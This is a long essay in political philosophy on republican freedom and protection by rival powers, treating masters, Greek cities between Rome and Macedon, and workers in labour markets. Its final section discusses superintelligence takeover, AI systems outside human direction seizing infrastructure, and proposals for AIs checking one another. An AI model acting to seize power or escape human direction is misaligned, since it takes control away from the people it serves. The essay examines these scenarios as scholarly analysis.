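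Pettit admits that a people might use its democratic procedures to go beyond the constitution, as Americans did when they introduced a new one in 1787, and that this could lead to persecution. But he treats this as a power the people might acquire. How reassuring that is depends on how easily they could acquire it. The customers in the segregated café needed no procedure or constitutional change, because they already had a plan from custom.

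The distinction refutes Kolodny's claim that domination is inescapable, but it requires republicans to use probability to measure the danger from a group that is not yet able to act, as Carter and Kramer do for every danger. So the two sides disagree about the kind master but could agree about the strangers in the park.

Some republicans would draw the line elsewhere. Icardi (2025), in *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination*, recommends Dorothea Gädeke's account, on which a power to interfere amounts to domination only if it rests on a lasting asymmetry in the structure of society. The customers of the segregated café and the slave's masters would count as dominators, but a random pair of neighbours would not, even if they had made a plan. Nor would a mugger who happens to catch someone alone at night, although Pettit thinks that a mugger does dominate his victim.

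Kolodny (2025), in *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, replies that this is really an account of social hierarchy. He thinks the republican worry about domination is an "unstable amalgam" of worries about being invaded and about being ranked below others, and that Gädeke has separated out the second. She explains well why the two cafés differ. But someone who says that an armed gang has no dominating power because its members lack social standing has given up the idea republicans started from, that being at another's mercy is enough to make a person unfree.

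### When the masters change their minds together

Whether or not the masters dominate him, the slave will want to know how likely they are to attack. Suppose, for illustration, that each master has a 10% chance of turning hostile in the coming year, and that they will attack if at least two of them are hostile.

If the masters turn hostile independently, the probability that exactly two do is 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.027. The probability that all three do is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. The slave's risk is therefore 0.028. If the masters always turn hostile together, perhaps because they all believe the same rumours, his risk is 0.1.

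| | Masters turn independently | Masters always turn together |
|---|---|---|
| Risk if any one master could attack alone | 0.271 | 0.1 |
| Risk if an attack takes two masters | 0.028 | 0.1 |
| Risk if an attack takes all three | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Chance that a hostile master finds at least one willing partner | 0.19 | 1 |

Needing a partner cuts the slave's risk by about nine-tenths if the masters decide independently. If they all turn hostile together, it gives him no protection, and adding more masters wouldn't help. The last row matters most to republicans because it shows how well A is protected if a given master is hostile. That master will fail to find a partner 81% of the time if the masters decide independently, but will always find one if they turn together.

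Real masters would also have to discover each other's hostility and agree on a plan. If they managed this only half the time, the risks of 0.028 and 0.1 would fall to 0.014 and 0.05. But an event that turns all the masters at once may also show each of them that the others have turned. News of a slave revolt on a neighbouring estate could frighten all three, and each would know without asking that the other two had heard it, whereas a master with a secret grudge would not know whether the others shared it.

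Neither of Simpson's tests distinguishes masters who tend to turn hostile together from masters who don't. Under the Can Do Together test, the benevolent masters have the power to attack in either case. Under the Can Do test, none of them has it, because the test changes one master's mind and holds the others' fixed, even if they would in fact all change their minds at once.

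## Greek cities protected by Rome against Macedon

Rivals with opposed interests may protect a weaker party from one another, unlike masters who all turn hostile to a slave together. Small Greek cities of the second century BC lived among such rivals. Here A is a city, B is the kingdom of Macedon, and C is Rome, which drove Macedon out of Greece. No Greek city could tell Rome what to do. Over the next fifty years Rome also defeated every power that could have restrained it, so we can compare the cities' position before and after those defeats.

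### The fetters of Greece

The Greek historian Polybius gives the fullest ancient account in *The Histories* (Loeb edition, 1926). King Philip V of Macedon kept garrisons at Corinth, Chalcis and Demetrias, which he called the fetters of Greece. Greek envoys told the Roman senate that as long as he held those three places, he could subdue the Greeks "any day he wished", whatever else he gave up. Like modern republicans, they objected to Philip's power to act at will as well as to what he had done.

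Philip saw himself as a protector. When an Aetolian politician asked why he had taken over the city of Lysimachia, he said that his soldiers there were guardians and not a garrison. He said they had kept out the Thracians, who emptied the city once he withdrew his men to fight Rome. He may have been right about the Thracians, but the citizens could not send his soldiers away, so his protection was hard to distinguish from a master's control.

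Rome defeated Philip in 197. The Aetolians, a league of Greek communities that had fought on Rome's side, wanted to depose him. The Roman general Flamininus refused, because he thought the Greeks needed a humbled Macedon to keep out the Thracians and Gauls. When an Aetolian objected that Philip would only rebuild his power, Flamininus replied that he would arrange the peace so that Philip could not wrong the Greeks "even if he wishes it". This is very close to the republican standard of robust protection. The treaty therefore took away Philip's garrisons and nearly all his warships instead of relying on his promises.

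The Aetolians pointed out that the senate's decree required Philip to free several named towns, mostly in Asia, but to hand his strongholds in Europe over to the Romans. They called this "a readjustment of masters". They had a grievance, since Flamininus had just refused them most of the towns they claimed, but their suspicion was reasonable. The Roman commissioners hesitated to give up the three fortresses for fear that Antiochus III, the king of Syria, would invade. Flamininus persuaded them to hand Corinth to the Achaean League, a federation of cities in southern Greece, but for the time being he kept Roman troops in its citadel and in the other two fortresses.

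At the Isthmian Games of 196 BC, a herald announced that eight peoples, beginning with the Corinthians, would be free, with their own laws and no garrisons or tribute. The crowd made him read it twice and almost crushed Flamininus, the Roman commander, while thanking him. In *Polybius, the Achaeans, and the 'Freedom of the Greeks'*, Eckstein (1990) interprets the promise as covering freedom from Rome as well as from Macedon. Rome withdrew its last garrisons in 194.

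### What still depended on Rome

Polybius offers a test for judging Greeks who bring in a foreign power. He defends politicians from Arcadia and Messene who had sided with an earlier Macedonian king against Sparta. He thinks they would have been traitors only if they had accepted garrisons or taken away their fellow citizens' laws and freedom of speech. The cities were free in 194 by that test. But the test covers only what the protector has done. Roman armies could return whenever the senate chose, and no city could stop them or make them come if Macedon attacked.

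People who relied on Rome understood this. Amynander, who ruled a small people next to Macedon, begged the allies to protect him from Philip's anger once the Romans had gone. In Boeotia, Rome's supporters told Flamininus that they would not be safe unless they killed Brachylles, the leader of the pro-Macedonian party. Flamininus said he would take no part but would not stop them, and three Aetolians and three Italian soldiers were to kill him. A Boeotian politician might now be able to face Philip without fear, but he had good reason to be careful around Flamininus.

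The nineteenth-century historian Theodor Mommsen, in *Second Macedonian War*, remarks that thoughtful people might have wondered whether freedom could be given as Rome gave it to the Greek cities. The difficulty is that Rome could take the freedom back, not that it was a gift. A master who legally frees his slave also gives him freedom, and the slave really has it if the master cannot take it back.

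### Menippus on liberty

In 192 the Aetolians met to decide whether to desert Rome for Antiochus. The Roman historian Livy reports that the king's ambassador, Menippus, told them it would have been best if Antiochus had intervened while Philip was still strong, because then the Romans would not have gained control of everything. Menippus said Antiochus could still put things right, but that this depended on a liberty that "exists by its own might and does not depend on another's will".

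Menippus was recruiting for a war. His party had told the Aetolians about elephants from India and enough gold to buy the Romans themselves. Earlier, at Rome, he had refused any agreement that would reduce Antiochus's own rule, which extended over Greek cities in Asia. Although the Aetolians had heard that liberty must not depend on another's will, they then voted to invite another protector, Antiochus, to liberate Greece and to arbitrate between them and Rome.

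The definition could be correct even though Menippus had a stake in it. Statements like his are central to Quentin Skinner's history of freedom. In *Liberty as Independence*, Skinner argues that people widely understood freedom this way until the late eighteenth century. He traces the idea to Sallust, Livy and Tacitus in a passage quoted in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*.

The Latin word for "will" in Menippus's sentence is *arbitrium*. Skinner takes arbitrary power in Livy to mean power to act entirely at one's own discretion, without any control. Arena, in *Arbitrium and potestas in Ancient Rome*, objects that classical writers mostly used *arbitrium* for a decision or judgement, and expected a good man's virtue to restrain it. The sense of mere whim became dominant much later. She adds that the Romans did not discuss whether power tracked the interests of the people under it or whether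 those people controlled it. So Roman texts cannot settle which of Pettit's two definitions is truly republican.

On Arena's reading, Menippus's claim is, if anything, more demanding, because he would be denying that liberty can depend even on someone else's *good* judgement. He also goes further than modern republicans by requiring liberty to stand on its own strength. By that standard, a citizen who needs courts to restrain a stronger neighbour would not be free, and neither would the people of nearly every small city. Liberty Fund's *Is Machiavelli Friend or Foe to Liberty* quotes Machiavelli's similar advice to princes to rely only on "your own decisions and your own strength".

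### From two great powers to one

Antiochus invaded and lost, and by 189 Rome had forced the Aetolians to submit. When Rome went to war with Philip's son Perseus in 171, Macedon was the last power in the region that could seriously check Rome.

Livy, in *The History of Rome*, describes three parties then among the leading men of the free cities. One supported Rome and another supported Perseus. The third, which he considers the most sensible, would have chosen Rome if it had to have a master, but would have preferred that neither side defeat the other, because if the two remained equally strong, one would always protect the weak from the other.

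"Always" is too optimistic, because each power still had to decide that a particular city was worth a war, and rival protectors can combine, as Philip and Antiochus reportedly did when they agreed to divide the overseas possessions of Egypt's child king. But a balance did give a city two powers it could appeal to, and each power had a reason not to drive the city to the other side. The third party did little to maintain this balance. Livy writes that its members watched in safety and silence while the other two parties quarrelled.

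Carthage, by contrast, already had only one protector. Rome had defeated it in 201, and Masinissa, the king of neighbouring Numidia, was taking its land. Carthage's envoys told the senate that they would rather be secure as Rome's slaves than free but exposed to Masinissa. The senate answered that it meant to preserve the old boundaries. Livy calls Rome the Carthaginians' sole protection, and says Masinissa expected to gain all of Africa if Rome lost to Perseus. But Carthage had no protection against Rome itself, which attacked the city in 149 and destroyed it three years later.

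Rome defeated Perseus at Pydna in 168 BC and abolished his monarchy. It then deported about a thousand leading Achaeans to Italy, including Polybius, although the Achaean League had been Rome's ally. Mommsen's *Third Macedonian War* finds signs after Pydna that Rome was less and less willing to tolerate even half-independent states. According to *Polybius on Rome*, Polybius eventually concluded that from 168 everyone accepted that they had to obey Roman orders. The League kept its institutions but was now a satellite of Rome.

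The terms announced at the Isthmian Games cannot explain the difference between the Greeks' position in 194 and the League's in 167, because neither was garrisoned. In 194 a city that Rome mistreated could turn to Antiochus or Macedon, but by 167 it could only appeal to Rome.

The last crisis began when Sparta tried to appeal to Rome separately from the Achaean League. *The Histories, Book XXXVIII, Chapters 3-11* recounts how the League then forbade its member cities to make such appeals. Sparta took up arms. The League's general named four leading Spartans for banishment, and they fled to Rome, where the senate ordered their restoration. Sparta had in Rome a third party that could restrain the League, but the League faced a power that nobody could restrain. In 147 Roman envoys told the Achaeans to give up several cities, including Sparta and Corinth. The Achaeans fought and lost, and in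 146 a Roman army destroyed Corinth.

The loss of Macedon as a counterweight to Rome does not explain all of this. Roman policy may have hardened for other reasons, and the Achaean leaders gambled recklessly. Carter and Kramer would ask how likely Rome was to intervene at each stage, since twenty-two years passed between Pydna and the destruction of Corinth. Republicans would reply that the League was already at Rome's mercy during those years, even while Rome left it alone.

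### Hiero's policy

About seventy years before Pydna, a weak ruler, King Hiero of Syracuse in Sicily, had tried to prevent such an outcome. When Carthage's mercenaries rebelled and cut off the city, it appealed to its allies. Hiero was a friend of Rome, yet he helped Carthage more readily than ever. Polybius explains that Hiero thought Carthage's survival would secure both his own possessions and his friendship with Rome. Presumably the Romans had more reason to value a friend in Sicily while Carthage remained their rival.

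Polybius approves of Hiero's policy. He says that nobody should help a state become so powerful that others dare not dispute with it, even over rights that everyone acknowledges. This is an argument about contestation, since Hiero wanted to remain able to disagree with Rome, though he did not expect to command it.

Unlike the third party in Livy, Hiero helped maintain the balance of power that protected him. Other Greeks had seen the same danger. In *Polybius 5.104*, Agelaus warns that whoever wins the war between Rome and Carthage will move against Greece next, and urges King Philip not to weaken the Greeks before then.

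Yet the Achaeans joined Rome against Philip, and Polybius thinks they would otherwise have faced utter destruction. Balancing can require a city to spare a dangerous neighbour now so that it has protection from a more distant power later. Helping Carthage was less risky for Hiero, because Carthage was in no position to attack him.

His policy also gave him influence but not control. Soon after the revolt, Rome took Sardinia from Carthage, and he could not prevent it. After he died, Syracuse changed sides and Rome captured it.

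### Republican proposals for weak states

Skinner also applies his idea of liberty to modern states. The Spectator's *How the concept of liberty has changed over time* connects it with Donald Trump's designs on Panama and Greenland, since a state can lose its autonomy without explicit coercion. Pettit worries that when a foreign power dominates a state, it also dominates the state's citizens, because it restricts what they can decide democratically.

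In *Resisting the Global Leviathan*, Linger (2017) traces how Pettit's remedies changed. In 1997 Pettit rejected protecting individuals by making them strong enough to resist one another, because he thought this would lead to a war of all against all. He preferred an authority that takes the power to interfere away from everyone. But in *A Republican Law of Peoples* (2010) he proposed that weak states form blocs to counterbalance strong ones, which global norms would also discipline. In *Just Freedom* (2014) he put more weight on multilateral agreements that would give every state a protected sphere of sovereign liberties.

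The power of a bloc of small states depends on which other powers exist. Suppose two great powers have strengths of 10 and 8, three small states have a strength of 1 each, and allies can add their strengths. One small state joining the weaker power raises its side only to 9, but all three raise it to 11, enough to outweigh the stronger power. If the weaker power disappears, the same bloc has 3 against 10. Blocs, of which the Achaean League was one, would therefore have helped the Greeks most while Macedon was still a great power.

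Linger objects that the 2014 plan relies on states to guarantee a system that restrains states. A state can break its vow to respect the rules, so the plan depends on self-restraint. This is a good objection to relying on something like Rome's declaration. It is weaker where other states can together punish whoever breaks the agreement, because the restraint is then external.

Linger wants an independent authority above states, with democratic control at every level. To discipline the strongest state, this authority would have to be stronger than that state, so the proposal depends on whether billions of people could share control of it. Pettit's difficulty about the size of each citizen's share of control would be far greater at that scale.

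Protecting states may also leave individuals exposed to domination. In ancient Greece, for example, a city's freedom did not protect its slaves. Linger imagines a country that closes its borders to all blue-eyed people. It coerces no other state, but it controls people in many of them. James Bohman's answer is a federated system in which citizens of different peoples can start deliberations and change the rules. Linger thinks this deals with domination that bypasses states but does not secure each state's ability to achieve justice at home.

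In *Bounding Power* (2007), the political scientist Daniel Deudney offers an alternative to both world government and a mere balance of power. He argues that republicans have always feared anarchy and hierarchy as dangers to security, and have tried to avoid both through mutual restraint. He calls an order built on such restraints a negarchy. A balance of power may preserve independent states where geography separates them, but as weapons make it easier for states to destroy one another, they need institutions that bind them together.

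Deudney's main historical example is the American union before the Civil War, in which the states accepted a common government but kept enough power, including their own militias, to restrain it. Unlike the Greek cities, they had a formal share in the power that protected them. But the arrangement did much more to protect slave states than slaves, and when eleven of those states tried to leave, it took a war to hold the union together.

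## Workers protected by competition between employers

A worker can often leave her employer, whereas a city between Rome and Macedon could appeal to one against the other but couldn't move away from both. Suppose A is a cook and B owns the restaurant where she works. If B cuts her pay or starts shouting at her, she can take a job across the street with C. C knows nothing about how she and B get along and only wants a good cook, but B treats her decently because C might hire her.

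### Leaving instead of complaining

The political theorist Robert Taylor argues in *Exit Left* (2017) that republicans should value competitive markets for the same reason they value the rule of law. In *Market Freedom as Antipower* (2013), he wrote that they should celebrate such markets, not just tolerate them.

Taylor's argument starts from a perfectly competitive labour market, with many employers and many workers, where workers lose nothing by changing jobs. An employer who pays less than the going wage loses his staff to other firms. According to Taylor, the employer has no power to interfere with workers at will, because supply and demand set the wage, and he cannot underpay them with impunity, because he would lose money by trying.

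C protects A by trying to make a profit, and B protects C's staff in the same way, whether or not they intend to. So A does not depend on anyone's kindness, and C's motive is probably more reliable than a patron's sympathy. Adam Smith similarly wrote that a tradesman with hundreds of customers is somewhat obliged to them all but "not absolutely dependent upon any one of them".

Taylor borrows the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between exit, which means leaving an organisation, and voice, which means staying and trying to change it. Republicans usually rely on voice, as when citizens vote, sue or protest. Taylor thinks exit can often replace it. Andrea, who gave Bob the key to her drinks cupboard, had to tell him what she wanted. If many people offered to look after keys, she could pick one who suited her and replace him if he was careless or gave in when she pleaded.

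The option of exit can also make voice more effective. B is more likely to listen to A's complaints if he knows she could leave, and if he listens, she may not need to leave.

Lovett's account supports Taylor's conclusion about perfect markets, because it holds that only dependent people can be dominated. A worker who can leave her employer without losing anything doesn't depend on him, whether or not he follows any rules.

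### Pettit's view of markets

Pettit reaches much the same conclusion, although he usually defends the control account. In a passage from 2006 that Taylor quotes, he says that in a well-functioning labour market "no one would be at the mercy of a master", because anyone who suffered arbitrary interference could go and work elsewhere. In 2007 he allowed that strong unions could also protect workers, but thought the most effective protection would be the ability to leave a job and live on an unconditional basic income from the state.

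He is less enthusiastic about markets than Taylor. He describes the right republican attitude to them as complacency, and he has sometimes sounded sceptical of economists' arguments for competition. *Liberty, Nondomination, Markets* (2019) argues that his major studies say almost nothing about markets, and that this is a serious problem for a theory that objects to the mere possibility of arbitrary interference. People in markets can affect one another's prospects all the time; for example, a rival restaurant could ruin B by charging less.

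Pettit argued in 1997 that, unless bargaining power is very unequal, a seller whose rival undercuts him can cut his own price in return, so he is not permanently exposed to interference. Taylor infers that an employer in a competitive market does not arbitrarily interfere with a worker by firing her. That is plausible if she can get an equally good job the next day, but much less so if she can't.

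### How competitive the market has to be

Monopsony, in which there is only one employer, is the opposite extreme from perfect competition. Taylor's example is the Anaconda Copper Mining Company, which dominated the labour market of Butte, Montana. A monopsonist may choose to pay more than it has to, but workers then rely on its generosity, like the slaves of a kind master.

Most employers fall somewhere in between. Economists measure where by the elasticity of the labour supply facing the firm, which is the percentage by which a firm's workforce grows when it raises its wage by 1%. Economists can estimate this by finding firms whose wages changed for an unrelated reason and observing how many people then joined or left.

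Suppose a restaurant group employs 100 cooks at $20 an hour and the elasticity is 4. To attract one more cook, an increase of 1%, it has to raise the wage by 0.25%, or 5 cents. If it pays all its cooks the same, the new cook costs it $25.05 an hour, which is her own wage of $20.05 plus a 5-cent raise for each of the other 100. So the group will stop hiring once an extra cook adds only about $25 an hour to its revenue, even though it pays her about $20.

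In general, if w is the wage, m is the amount that the last worker hired adds to the firm's revenue, and ε is the elasticity, the most profitable wage is

w = m × ε/(1 + ε).

With an elasticity of 4, workers receive four-fifths of what the last worker hired adds. The gap between their pay and that amount shrinks slowly as the elasticity rises. The last column of the table shows how many workers would leave if the firm cut their pay by 5%, assuming the elasticity stayed the same.

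| Elasticity | Wage as a share of what the last worker adds | Share of staff who leave after a 5% pay cut |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% |
| 4 | 80% | 19% |
| 9 | 90% | 37% |
| 19 | 95% | 62% |
| 99 | 99% | 99% |

The wage gap measures what economists call exploitation. For republicans, the last column matters more, because it shows roughly how many people would put up with worse treatment. With an elasticity of 4, about four-fifths of B's cooks would stay if he did something to them that they disliked as much as a 5% pay cut.

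Those who stay may still have some protection. If B has to treat all his cooks alike, he may hold back for fear of losing the fifth who would leave, and the others benefit. A's protection then comes from her more mobile colleagues as well as from C. But B may be able to single people out. Taylor notes that employers with market power can pay less to groups who are less likely to leave. B could likewise be polite to most of his staff and shout only at the cook whose sick child keeps her from moving. Even if the average elasticity is high, she may have reason to fear him.

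Taylor accepts that real markets will rarely come close to perfect competition. He replies that real governments never fully achieve the rule of law either, and republicans still treat it as an ideal to approach.

### The cost of leaving

Nien-hê Hsieh, another republican, doubts that a right to leave is enough, because workers who leave may face unemployment and poverty while they look for another job.

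Suppose A earns $3,200 a month and C would pay her the same. It takes her two months without pay to find C, and moving costs $2,000, so leaving costs her $8,400. If she expects to stay in her next job for two years, that comes to $350 a month, or about 11% of her pay. B can make her job worse by that much before leaving is worth it. If the search takes six months, the figure is about 28%. And she can't leave if she has no savings and can't borrow the money.

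Hsieh would therefore give workers a right to contest decisions inside the firm, for example through unions. Taylor prefers to make it easier for workers to leave. He recommends better information about jobs, vouchers for people who need to move, grants of capital, a basic income, and strict laws against collusion between employers. If unemployment benefits replaced half of A's wages during a two-month job search, the burden B could impose on her would fall from 11% to about 7%.

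Making it easier for workers to leave can at first make things worse for those who stay. Hirschman worried that the people best able to leave a failing organisation are often those who would have complained most effectively. If B's two most experienced cooks leave, the rest may lose the only colleagues he listened to. Taylor's answer is to keep making it easier to leave until even the worst-off workers can.

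Taylor opposes relying on workplace regulation because inspectors need discretion to decide what counts as abuse, and they can use it to extract bribes or pursue grudges. A law that strengthens unions everywhere may also give them power over small firms that have no power over their workers. But inspectors and unions can have external checks on them too, and Taylor's own policies need officials to decide which employers to prosecute. He admits this but hopes his policies require less discretion.

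Managers would keep some discretion under Taylor's proposals, since someone has to decide who does what. He compares a worker to a diner who orders the chef's choice at a sushi restaurant. The chef decides what she eats, but he doesn't dominate her, because she expects to enjoy it, he has to stay within what both of them understand by the order, and she can eat elsewhere next time. The comparison is fair when changing jobs is easy, but A would lose $8,400, which is much more than a diner loses by choosing badly.

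The order of reforms therefore matters. Taylor would also let employers dismiss workers without showing good cause. If a government did this before making it cheap to leave a job, B could threaten at any time to dismiss A, which would cost A $8,400. Taylor warns that adopting only some of his policies may increase domination.

### Free to leave any employer, but not all of them

Even if A could leave B without losing anything, she might still have to work for someone. *Debating Basic Income* (2017) attributes this objection to Marx, who said that workers can choose which employer exploits them but go hungry if they choose none.

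Labour republicans make a similar objection in terms of domination. They take their name from a nineteenth-century movement that wanted workers to control their own workplaces. The political theorist Alex Gourevitch, who has revived the movement's ideas, argues that Pettit lacks an adequate account of structural domination, in which workers are subject to the owners of capital in general. On this view, a worker who moves from B to C only changes masters, as the Aetolians said of the Roman settlement.

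Competition doesn't answer this objection, because employers compete only over terms they might gain by changing. Suppose every restaurant owner in town dislikes cooks who talk about politics, whether or not the owners have agreed to act together. A cook can leave any of them, but she will have to keep quiet wherever she goes unless someone expects to profit from hiring outspoken cooks.

Lovett and Pettit would ask who dominates A here. They say that structures such as laws and customs dominate people only in a derived sense, by giving other agents power over them. If no employer acting alone can do much to A, and the employers cannot act together as a team, it is hard to name anyone who dominates her. Labour republicans can reply that she has to please an employer to make a living, and that it hardly helps her that no particular employer is responsible.

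Taylor replies to Gourevitch that his proposals would let workers stop being employees. With a capital grant, A could open her own restaurant, perhaps with other cooks as partners, and a basic income would let her refuse every job. Jubb (2008) similarly holds in *Basic Income, Republican Freedom, and Effective Market Power* that either a right to exit or effective market power would guarantee republican freedom in markets.

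This reply is a large concession, because competition between employers now provides only part of A's protection, and the rest comes from having money of her own. Whether the reply succeeds depends on how much she gets. A basic income too small to live on would let her search for longer, but she would still have to find an employer. If the government could cut the payment whenever it liked, she would depend on the government instead.

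*Non-Domination, Workplace Republicanism, and the Justification of Worker Voice and Control* describes a split within republicanism. Pettit and Lovett think existing regulations, free exchange and a basic income sufficiently protect workers from employers, while "workplace republicans" disagree.

### Employers who stop competing

Employers can also agree not to compete. Taylor cites Google, Apple, Intel and Adobe, which secretly agreed not to solicit one another's employees. Their engineers still had the legal right to resign and apply elsewhere, but they no longer received offers that might have raised their pay, and they didn't know why.

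Hospitals have also colluded on nurses' pay, under the name of "wage standardization". Even a large city may have only a few hospitals, so each can easily find out what the others pay. The most dangerous form of collusion is the blacklist. Pettit wrote in 1997 that if the employers in an area can together shut out anyone who displeases them, and unemployment means destitution, we can see why socialists called workers wage slaves.

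Laws against collusion make competition more robust, but they bring back the state as a protector. On the control account, that may be an advantage, because A has no say over C but shares control of a government that can punish B and C for conspiring against her.

### Shoppers and boycotters

It is still unclear whether a worker who can leave *controls* her employer's power or only benefits from limits on it. Lovett and Pettit help clarify this by comparing shoppers with boycotters. Unlike ordinary shoppers, boycotters act together for one purpose, though they may agree about nothing else and are not a permanent organisation with a will of its own.

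Workers who leave B one at a time are like the shoppers. One goes because of the shouting, another to live nearer her parents, and a third for better pay. Together they may force B to raise wages, though none of them intended that, and he may never learn that the shouting was a problem. A strike is like a boycott, because the strikers agree on a demand and B knows what would satisfy them.

So the cooks who leave influence B without directing him, and by Pettit's definition they do not control how he runs the restaurant. But A does control whether she remains subject to him. She doesn't need an official to take up her case or a pass from her employer to go and look for work. On the control account, this is an advantage over the slaves in Trinidad, who had to persuade the protector to act. A has this advantage only as long as C has a job for her, which she doesn't control.

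Taylor admits that some readers may find it absurd to call people free because they are all powerless over something as important as prices. He replies that a democracy may reasonably leave some decisions to a mechanism nobody controls, such as a lottery for school places, provided citizens approve of the mechanism and supervise it. This gives citizens control over whether to have competitive markets, but not over how those markets affect them.

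### People whose work nobody wants

Competition protects A because C wants to hire her. If restaurants lose customers in a recession, or if diners lose interest in the one cuisine she knows, C may stop hiring, and B will have more power over her even though he has done nothing to gain it. Competition between AI systems would likewise fail to protect people if the systems had nothing to gain from them.

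Taylor accepts that exit can't protect everyone. People with severe mental disabilities, and many elderly people, may be unable to use it, so he would protect them through regulation or perhaps a say in decisions. Farmworkers who are in California illegally are often afraid to apply for state help. In some areas a few families have long owned the land, which makes collusion between employers likely. He would rather give these workers legal status and prosecute employers who collude, but if that is politically impossible, he thinks a union may be better than nothing.

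Many people fall between these workers and the engineers at Google; employers want them, but not very much. A surgeon can look her hospital's managers in the eye because three other hospitals would hire her tomorrow. The hospital's cleaners may have the same legal right to resign, but it would take them months to find other work. Republicans want people to enjoy the basic liberties on equal terms, but competition gives the most protection to workers who are expensive to replace.

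## People protected by AI systems that restrain one another

A cook has some power over an employer who would lose money if she left. People might have no such power over an AI system that could do all their work better than they can. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that such a system would dominate people even if it were kind to them. He is describing a system that nothing else could stop. If there were several equally powerful systems, each might stop the others from harming people, but the people they protected could not direct any of them.

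### Why a friendly AI would still be a master

The philosopher Sparrow starts from a 1970 remark by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. Minsky said that once computers got control, people would survive "at their sufferance" and, with luck, as pets. Many who take this danger seriously hope to solve what they call the Friendly AI problem, which is how to make sure that a superintelligence, a system far more capable than humans at almost everything, will keep caring about human interests.

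Sparrow thinks people would be unfree even if someone solved this problem, because a friendly superintelligence would still have what Pettit, in his 1997 book, called arbitrary power over them. They would be like a pet dog that has the run of the house but is still under its owner's power.

Defenders of Friendly AI could say that its interference would not be arbitrary, because it would interfere only in people's interests. Sparrow answers that this also describes a benevolent dictator. He thinks power that serves people's interests is compatible with their freedom only if they could resist it.

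The AI might instead ask people what they want and then work out the best way to achieve it, much as civil servants carry out a parliament's decisions. Sparrow sees some merit in this but thinks it is not enough. He argues that power must be "hostage to reason", meaning that rulers must justify what they do and that something must stop them if citizens are not convinced. Citizens can overthrow a government as a last resort, but people who write about superintelligence usually assume that it could defeat any human attempt to limit its power. If so, it could consult people regularly and still ignore them whenever it disagreed.

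Suppose the AI were guaranteed never to want to harm anyone. Sparrow admits that this pushes republican intuitions to their limits. But the machine could still harm people if it wanted to, so he concludes that they would still be subject to its will. They would be free only if the machine *could not* act against their interests, presumably because its design made it unable to want to.

Never wanting something is different from being unable to want it, though the difference may seem too fine to matter. If engineers could predict every situation an AI would ever meet, and could prove that it would want to help people in all of them, it would never harm anyone, though it might have done so in some situation that never arises. If its design ruled out the wish to harm people in every possible situation, it would be more like a person whose neurosis truly disables him, and Pettit does count such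 a disability as a check. Sparrow doubts that people could build such limits into a superintelligence, or that a machine with them would still be an agent. Fixed motives would also be dangerous if the machine's idea of people's interests differed from their own.

Sparrow also applies the eyeball test. He expects people to pander to an AI, as cats and dogs please their owners, in case it turned against them. This is convincing if the AI merely happens to be friendly, but less so if it is guaranteed to be friendly, because people who knew about the guarantee would gain nothing by flattery. The guaranteed AI might therefore pass the eyeball test and still count as a dominator on Pettit's definition.

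Sparrow concludes that anyone who thinks superintelligence is a real risk should reconsider whether to do AI research. He takes no view on how large the risk is, and he allows that it might sometimes be wise for people to become an AI's pets. Carter and Kramer would treat a friendly superintelligence as another gentle giant and ask how likely it was to turn hostile.

### Several systems instead of one

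Sparrow's argument assumes that only the AI's own wishes could stop it from harming people. Suppose instead that there are three AI systems, each strong enough to overpower people and none under human direction. Any of them would gain by seizing people's power stations, but the other two would resist, because the power stations would make the one that seized them stronger than they are. When one system threatens A, that system is B and the other two are C.

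The rivals would be protecting themselves, so A could not count on them to stop everything that harmed her. The figures below are invented for a case in which it takes both rivals to stop a third system, and each will do its part if it would lose more by not acting than by acting.

| What one system does | Loss to each rival if it succeeds | Cost to each rival of stopping it | What the rivals do |
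|---|---|---|---|
| Seizes a country's power stations | 4 | 3 | Stop it |
| Clears a village to build on the land | 0.5 | 1 | Let it happen |
| Cuts off A's income because she criticised it | 0 | 0.1 | Let it happen |

AI systems that restrain one another could protect people from conquest without protecting their basic liberties. A person might live in a country that no AI system dared to seize and still have to watch what she said about those systems. The systems would restrain one another from smaller harms only if they needed people for something or had agreed to treat any harm to a person as a breach of the rules.

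### Proposals for AI systems that check one another

The science fiction writer David Brin argues for something like this in *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, an article for WIRED. He argues that once AI systems work too fast for people to follow, only other AI systems could hold them to account. They should compete, and report one another for lying and cheating. He thinks this requires each system to have a separate identity, with an address in the real world and what the novelist Vernor Vinge called a true name. He compares this to carrying a driving licence. He wants the systems to have the power and the encouragement to hold one another accountable, rather than be ruled by a central agency or slow human laws.

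Brin thinks the usual alternatives would all end badly. Companies could control AI systems as feudal lords controlled their warriors, governments could try to keep up by regulating them, or the systems could copy themselves until nobody controlled them. He instead proposes what he calls reciprocal accountability. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Come About?*, he explains that this requires many different kinds of minds in fair competition.

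Foresight Institute, which promotes emerging technologies, quotes a passage in which people "peer upward" at powerful minds that contend "politely, and under civil rules". It traces the idea to the roboticist Hans Moravec's book *Mind Children*. IEET's *The Real Reason to Ensure AI Rights* compares such an arrangement to today's politics, in which most citizens do not understand the details of policy or finance but feel reassured when they see powerful people holding one another to account. Future AI leaders might despair of human voters, but truly wise ones would keep the arrangement because they would recognise that they might be wrong.

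The comparison is less reassuring than it sounds because citizens today can vote powerful people out of office whether or not those people are wise. If citizens kept their votes only because AI leaders were wise enough to respect them, they would depend on those leaders' goodwill. The words "under civil rules" also matter, because competitors who obey rules protect people better than rivals who merely fear one another. But somebody has to enforce the rules, and Brin would leave much of that to the AI systems themselves.

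The engineer Eric Drexler also wants AI systems to check one another, but under human direction. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (Drexler 2025) describes an arrangement in which some systems compete to propose and criticise plans, humans choose between them, and other systems carry out the chosen plan or monitor progress and report back.

Two much less established writers come closer to doing so. Wu (2022), in the student dissertation *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, argues that several competing systems would probably be safer for people than one. Song, in the self-published *The Many Kings Problem*, predicts that people will survive because AI systems will never be able to agree to get rid of them.

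### Whether the balance would last

The balance would end if one system defeated the others. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that the first superintelligence might gain a large enough lead to disable its competitors and take permanent control. Wu replies that a leader needs time to turn a breakthrough into power, and that its rivals need only enough strength to resist. Scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, but nobody tested an atomic bomb until 1945, and the United States did not control the world even then. A lead therefore need not be decisive, though the example is weaker evidence about AI systems that could improve themselves, since they might move much faster than the people who built the bomb. Wu also accepts that competition could go very badly. In the worst case, the systems would enslave people for as long as people were useful, then let them die out.

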